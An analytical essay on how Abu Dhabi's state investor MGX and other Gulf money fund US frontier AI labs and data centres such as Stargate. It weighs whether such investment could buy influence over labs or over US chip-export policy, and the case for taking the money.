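By September 2025 OpenAI had broadened the name Stargate to cover almost everything it was doing to obtain chips and data centres, including projects that began before the White House announcement. That month OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, but not MGX, announced five more sites, which brought the plans to nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion, according to SoftBank (2025). By April 2026 OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, the Financial Times reported, and was calling Stargate an "umbrella" for its computing strategy.

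The data centres exist, but much of the capacity OpenAI had secured by April 2026 cannot have been built by then. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which OpenAI published that month, reports that the company had secured more than 10 GW in the United States, three years ahead of its target date. It had signed up more than 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days.

The flagship site is in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle and the data-centre start-up Crusoe began construction before the Stargate announcement. OpenAI trained its GPT-5.5 model there, and the campus was nearly complete by November 2026. That month, Oracle raised $20 billion, about half by selling shares and half by borrowing, and said its infrastructure contract with OpenAI was fully funded (Faisal, 2026, *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*). The funding also includes credit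 from Oracle's suppliers.

SoftBank is involved mainly through its subsidiary SB Energy, which develops and owns a 1 GW campus in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI controls the design, signs a long lease and owns part of SB Energy. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in SB Energy, which raised another $800 million from the investment firm Ares, according to OpenAI (2026).

A third developer, Vantage Data Centers, is building a campus called Stargate Frontier in Shackelford County, Texas. Construction was well under way in October 2026, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. Vantage and Oracle are also OpenAI's partners at Port Washington in Wisconsin.

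OpenAI's largest agreement, from August 2026, is for about 8 GW in Pike County, Ohio, where construction will continue until 2032. SB Energy will build and own the campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), Nvidia's lawyers on the deal. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW, which reduces the risk of leasing to a company with OpenAI's finances.

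The foreign government money behind the Ohio project is Japanese. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, Japan is funding 9.2 GW of gas-fired power for the site under a 2025 trade deal.

MGX does not appear in these accounts of who owns and finances the American sites, though it could have an indirect stake through one of the companies involved. It does help OpenAI pay the rent by buying OpenAI shares. OpenAI plans to pay for the Ohio capacity out of revenue, cash flow and "capital raised", according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*, and MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March. MGX's share purchases may well have done more to fund OpenAI's data centres than its Stargate pledge has.

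### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a separate project that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. It is a $30 billion, 1 GW cluster and the first phase of a planned 5 GW campus that the US and UAE presidents unveiled in May 2025. The full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 G42 still expected the first 0.2 GW to start operating by the end of the year. The plans for the rest are less certain. During the war that began in February, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video identifying Stargate UAE as a possible target. People familiar with the plans told Reuters that officials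 now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some facilities underground. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

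## Can Gulf capital shape frontier labs? The argument step by step

MGX has about 1 per cent of the general vote at Anthropic and no known board seat at any frontier lab. Anyone who worries about its investments has to argue that money can bring influence in some other way. That argument has four premises:

1. Frontier labs depend on Gulf money.
2. MGX would use its influence for the government of Abu Dhabi, and not only to make a profit.
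3. An investor can influence a lab without votes or a board seat.
4. US safeguards are too weak to prevent this.

### Do the labs need Gulf money?

The best evidence that they do comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 20 July 2025 he told staff in a Slack memo, which WIRED obtained, that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, he estimated the capital available in the Middle East at "easily $100B or more". He thought it would be "substantially harder" to stay at the frontier without that capital, and admitted that taking it would enrich "dictators".

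Anthropic had been more selective about investors before. The American Bazaar cites CNBC's report that the company had declined Saudi money. Anthropic did so on national security grounds when the FTX estate was selling its Anthropic shares, but the refusal did not extend to Mubadala.

According to WIRED, Amodei still opposed large training clusters in the Gulf, because an authoritarian government could use control over the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He was willing to accept a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" because a shareholder gets no chips or models. OpenAI, by contrast, has MGX as a shareholder and is also working with G42 on Stargate UAE.

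A year after the memo, the labs had far more choice. AI companies raised $416.6 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to Dealroom figures reported by Ya Libnan. MGX's target of about $10 billion of deals a year, which includes data centres and chips, is about 2 per cent of that six-month total. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it. In the flotation that followed, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, according to the Gulf News headline on Varghese's article.

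But the labs' spending plans are also enormous. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's prospectus. Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts other contracts too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so it must either keep growing very fast or raise a lot more money. If other investors lost interest in AI, a state with a long horizon could become much more important. OpenAI is more exposed because it has not yet gone public.

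The Iran war does not seem to have reduced MGX's investment in the labs. After the war began in February 2026, MGX bought more shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and closed its fund, though investors may have promised much of the fund's money before the war. The effect on other Gulf investors is less clear. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese site that published 卜's report on MGX, ran a headline in late May about an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund selling billions of dollars of American shares, and another two weeks later about Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds putting billions into SpaceX's IPO.

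So the labs depend on very large amounts of capital, but in 2026 they could have replaced MGX's share. Amodei's memo described a tighter capital market, and those conditions could return.

### Would MGX act for the state?

The Intercept set out the case against MGX as an owner in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, published in June 2026. The month before, Anthropic had argued in a policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The Intercept pointed out that one of Anthropic's own shareholders belongs to such a government. The UAE has no political parties, open elections or free press. The US State Department's human rights report for 2024 cites credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and repression of people abroad. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the country 18 points out of 100.

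The Intercept also collects allegations about Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both MGX and G42. In 2020 Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, placed him at the centre of several hacking and surveillance operations. The New York Times had reported a year earlier that the Emirati government was spying on users of a messaging app called ToTok, and Marczak linked the app to Tahnoon through G42. A 2025 WIRED profile of Tahnoon quoted a former G42 engineer as saying that AI analysed all of ToTok's voice, video and text chats for activity the government considered suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX did not respond.

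These allegations suggest what the state might want from AI, and that companies under the same chairman have already served its security aims, but none of them is about how MGX behaves as a shareholder. The state can get some of what it wants by paying for it. The Intercept found from internet records that G42 and MGX had both set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools.

MGX presents itself as a commercial investor, and most of its purchases fit that description. According to Varghese, its board reviewed a $5 billion funding round in October for Databricks, which helps businesses build AI applications with their own data. In November MGX invested again in Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. Neither deal has an obvious security motive. MGX also has to produce returns for the outside investors in its fund.

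A state investor can pursue profit almost all the time and still follow instructions on the few occasions when the state cares. MGX's ordinary deals would look the same whether or not it followed such instructions. Given who sits on its board, MGX is unlikely to refuse a serious request from the government. It is unknown whether the government has ever made such a request about a lab.

### Can money bring influence without votes?

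**The hope of more money.** In the same memo, Amodei conceded that Gulf investors would gain "some soft power" over Anthropic, because a company that hopes for their money in later rounds finds it harder to refuse them. He proposed to take what they would invest without conditions and refuse any conditions they asked for.

This kind of leverage depends on how much more money the lab expects to need and who else would provide it. An investor with a 1 per cent stake and $40 billion left to spend may get more attention from the lab than one with 5 per cent and nothing left. Anthropic's flotation has weakened MGX's position there, since Anthropic can now sell shares to the public. MGX's position is probably stronger at OpenAI, which still needs new capital for its data centres.

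**Information from rivals.** MGX's directors discussed the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI at the same meeting in October 2026, while both companies were preparing for possible listings. An investor in both can compare costs and forecasts that neither lab would show the other, which helps it decide where to invest. If the information reached G42, it could also help G42 negotiate with a lab. Confidentiality agreements normally forbid passing it on, but G42's chief executive was one of MGX's founding directors, and it is hard to check whether a director uses what he learned at one company in his work for another. He would still learn very little from financial reports about how to build a model.

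**Reluctance to criticise.** Anthropic's policy paper focused on China and did not mention MGX's stake. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Anthropic's Emirati ownership suggests its arguments against authoritarianism are more a "cynical policy position" than sincere. But the paper could also have focused on China because China has its own frontier AI developers and Washington treats the UAE as a partner. A better test would be whether Anthropic has become less willing to oppose chip exports to the Gulf since MGX invested, though its silence could be hard to interpret.

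No documented case shows MGX changing a decision at a frontier lab. The two possible cases are unconvincing. Anthropic reversed its position on Gulf money because it wanted the capital, and it did so before its known funding rounds with MGX. OpenAI chose Abu Dhabi for a Stargate site in May 2025, seven months after MGX first bought its shares, but it had already announced a partnership with G42 in October 2023, before MGX existed.

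The Intercept concedes that MGX's influence is probably limited, because it joined late funding rounds and its stake is likely small. Anthropic has also resisted a much more powerful government, that of the United States. Earlier in 2026 it refused to drop its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, even though this hurt the company considerably. It could probably refuse a 1 per cent shareholder too. It might still avoid annoying one over something minor, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

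### Are US safeguards too weak?

The main safeguard on foreign investment is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that the Treasury leads. CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, extended its reach to smaller investments in companies that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier lab almost certainly qualifies. But CFIUS can review a non-controlling investment only if the investor gets at least one of these:

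- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings or nominate a member
- access to important technical information that is not public
- a role, beyond voting its shares, in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data

CFIUS can therefore review a 1 per cent stake that comes with an observer's seat, but it may not be able to review a larger stake with none of these rights. Financial information doesn't count as technical information. If MGX's shares in the labs are as passive as they appear, CFIUS probably has no power to review them. It may have looked at some of them anyway, but it keeps its cases confidential.

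CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block one. These powers work reasonably well against an investor that wants access to a lab's technology. They do little about soft power, because a lab's hope of future funding is not a contractual right.

Current policy makes investment from friendly countries easier. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a fast-track process for investors from allied and partner countries, on condition that they keep their distance from American adversaries such as China. In the same order, he welcomed passive investment from all foreign investors. The Treasury began setting up the fast track that May.

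### Does the influence run through Washington?

Abu Dhabi might not need to influence the labs if it could influence the government that regulates them. Above all, it has wanted advanced chips from the United States, and the Commerce Department decides who may export them.

MGX has two financial links to people or decisions close to President Trump. In March 2025 it agreed to invest $2 billion in Binance, and paid in USD1, a stablecoin from World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. World Liberty promises to exchange each of these digital tokens for one dollar. It invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn it $80 million a year for as long as the holders kept the tokens. MGX could have paid in dollars or in a more established stablecoin.

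The other link is TikTok. A 2024 law, passed over fears of foreign government influence, required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the American business, and left the president to decide whether a sale met that requirement. Trump approved one in September 2025. MGX, Oracle and Silver Lake each took 15 per cent of the new company, and an MGX executive joined its board. The deal gave Abu Dhabi's state investor a formal say in TikTok's American business, which it does not appear to have at any frontier lab.

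IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reports that Aryam Investment 1, a separate investor with ties to Tahnoon, bought 49 per cent of World Liberty itself for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal dated the agreement to January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration.

Favourable decisions on chips followed. In May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the Abu Dhabi AI campus. That November the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips. In July 2026 the department moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). G42 and its subsidiary Core42 no longer need licences for advanced chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026).

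The bureau treated MGX less favorably than G42. It promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX to export chips and servers to the UAE, but did not put MGX on the list of approved companies, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. MGX projects therefore still need licences unless another exemption applies. It is still odd for an export rule to single out an investment firm.

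This sequence is suspicious, but it does not prove an exchange. The Commerce Department had other reasons for the July rule, including the UAE's role in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. President Biden had also already made the UAE a "Major Defense Partner" in September 2024. In November 2025, Saudi Arabia's Humain got permission for the same number of chips on the same day as G42, and Humain has no known stake in World Liberty. That comparison is imperfect, because Saudi companies have had other business with the Trump family.

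The Biden administration had planned to cap chip exports to most countries, including the UAE, and the Trump administration dropped the plan after the money arrived. Showing that the money was the reason would require evidence of a request or a promise, or of officials overruling advice to benefit an investor. No such evidence is public. IBTimes UK reports that World Liberty and the White House deny any conflict of interest.

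Democrats in Congress have pursued the matter without Republican support. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) argued that the family's cryptocurrency businesses let foreign governments pay the president secretly. House Oversight Committee Democrats published an interim staff analysis, *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), in January. In June, Senate Democrats alleged that the UAE had received a series of favourable decisions after investing in the family's business (IANS, *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy*, 2026). After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify (ChinaTechNews, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). As the minority party, Democrats could not normally force MGX or World Liberty to hand over documents. In late November a Democratic lawmaker was still asking about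 the timing of the World Liberty purchase.

### The case for taking the money

Supporters of Gulf investment think it mostly gives the United States influence over Abu Dhabi, rather than giving Abu Dhabi influence over American labs. Abu Dhabi can choose between American and Chinese technology, and these supporters would rather it depended on the United States. G42 agreed to remove its equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and sold its shares in Chinese technology companies around the time of its 2024 deal with Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion. No frontier lab is known to have changed its behaviour nearly as clearly for MGX.

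The July 2026 rule follows the same logic. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the UAE's commitments to protect sensitive American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). But Steptoe notes that the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau extends them. Abu Dhabi has more to lose from a dispute, because an Emirati data centre without new American chips would soon fall behind, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic could look for another investor.

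MGX's shares may strengthen the relationship. With an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic alone, Abu Dhabi has a strong financial reason to want American labs to succeed and to keep their technology away from Chinese competitors. Its money also helps pay for US data centres, through Aligned and its purchases of OpenAI shares. These data centres are under American law whoever owns the shares, and the US government could stop a foreign owner from misusing them.

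This case is in some tension with the reassuring answer on dependence. MGX's money adds little to American capacity if the labs could easily replace it, and if they could not, MGX has more leverage than its small stakes suggest. The benefit is probably greatest for data centres, where projects need a lot of capital for a long time and lenders have already turned OpenAI down.

Closer ties also carry a risk for people in the UAE. Chips and models that keep the country away from Chinese suppliers could help its government watch its own citizens, and export rules meant to stop technology reaching China do not necessarily prevent that. Most of the strategic benefit comes from Abu Dhabi's need for chips, so the United States could demand the same safeguards in exchange for them even if MGX owned no shares in the labs.
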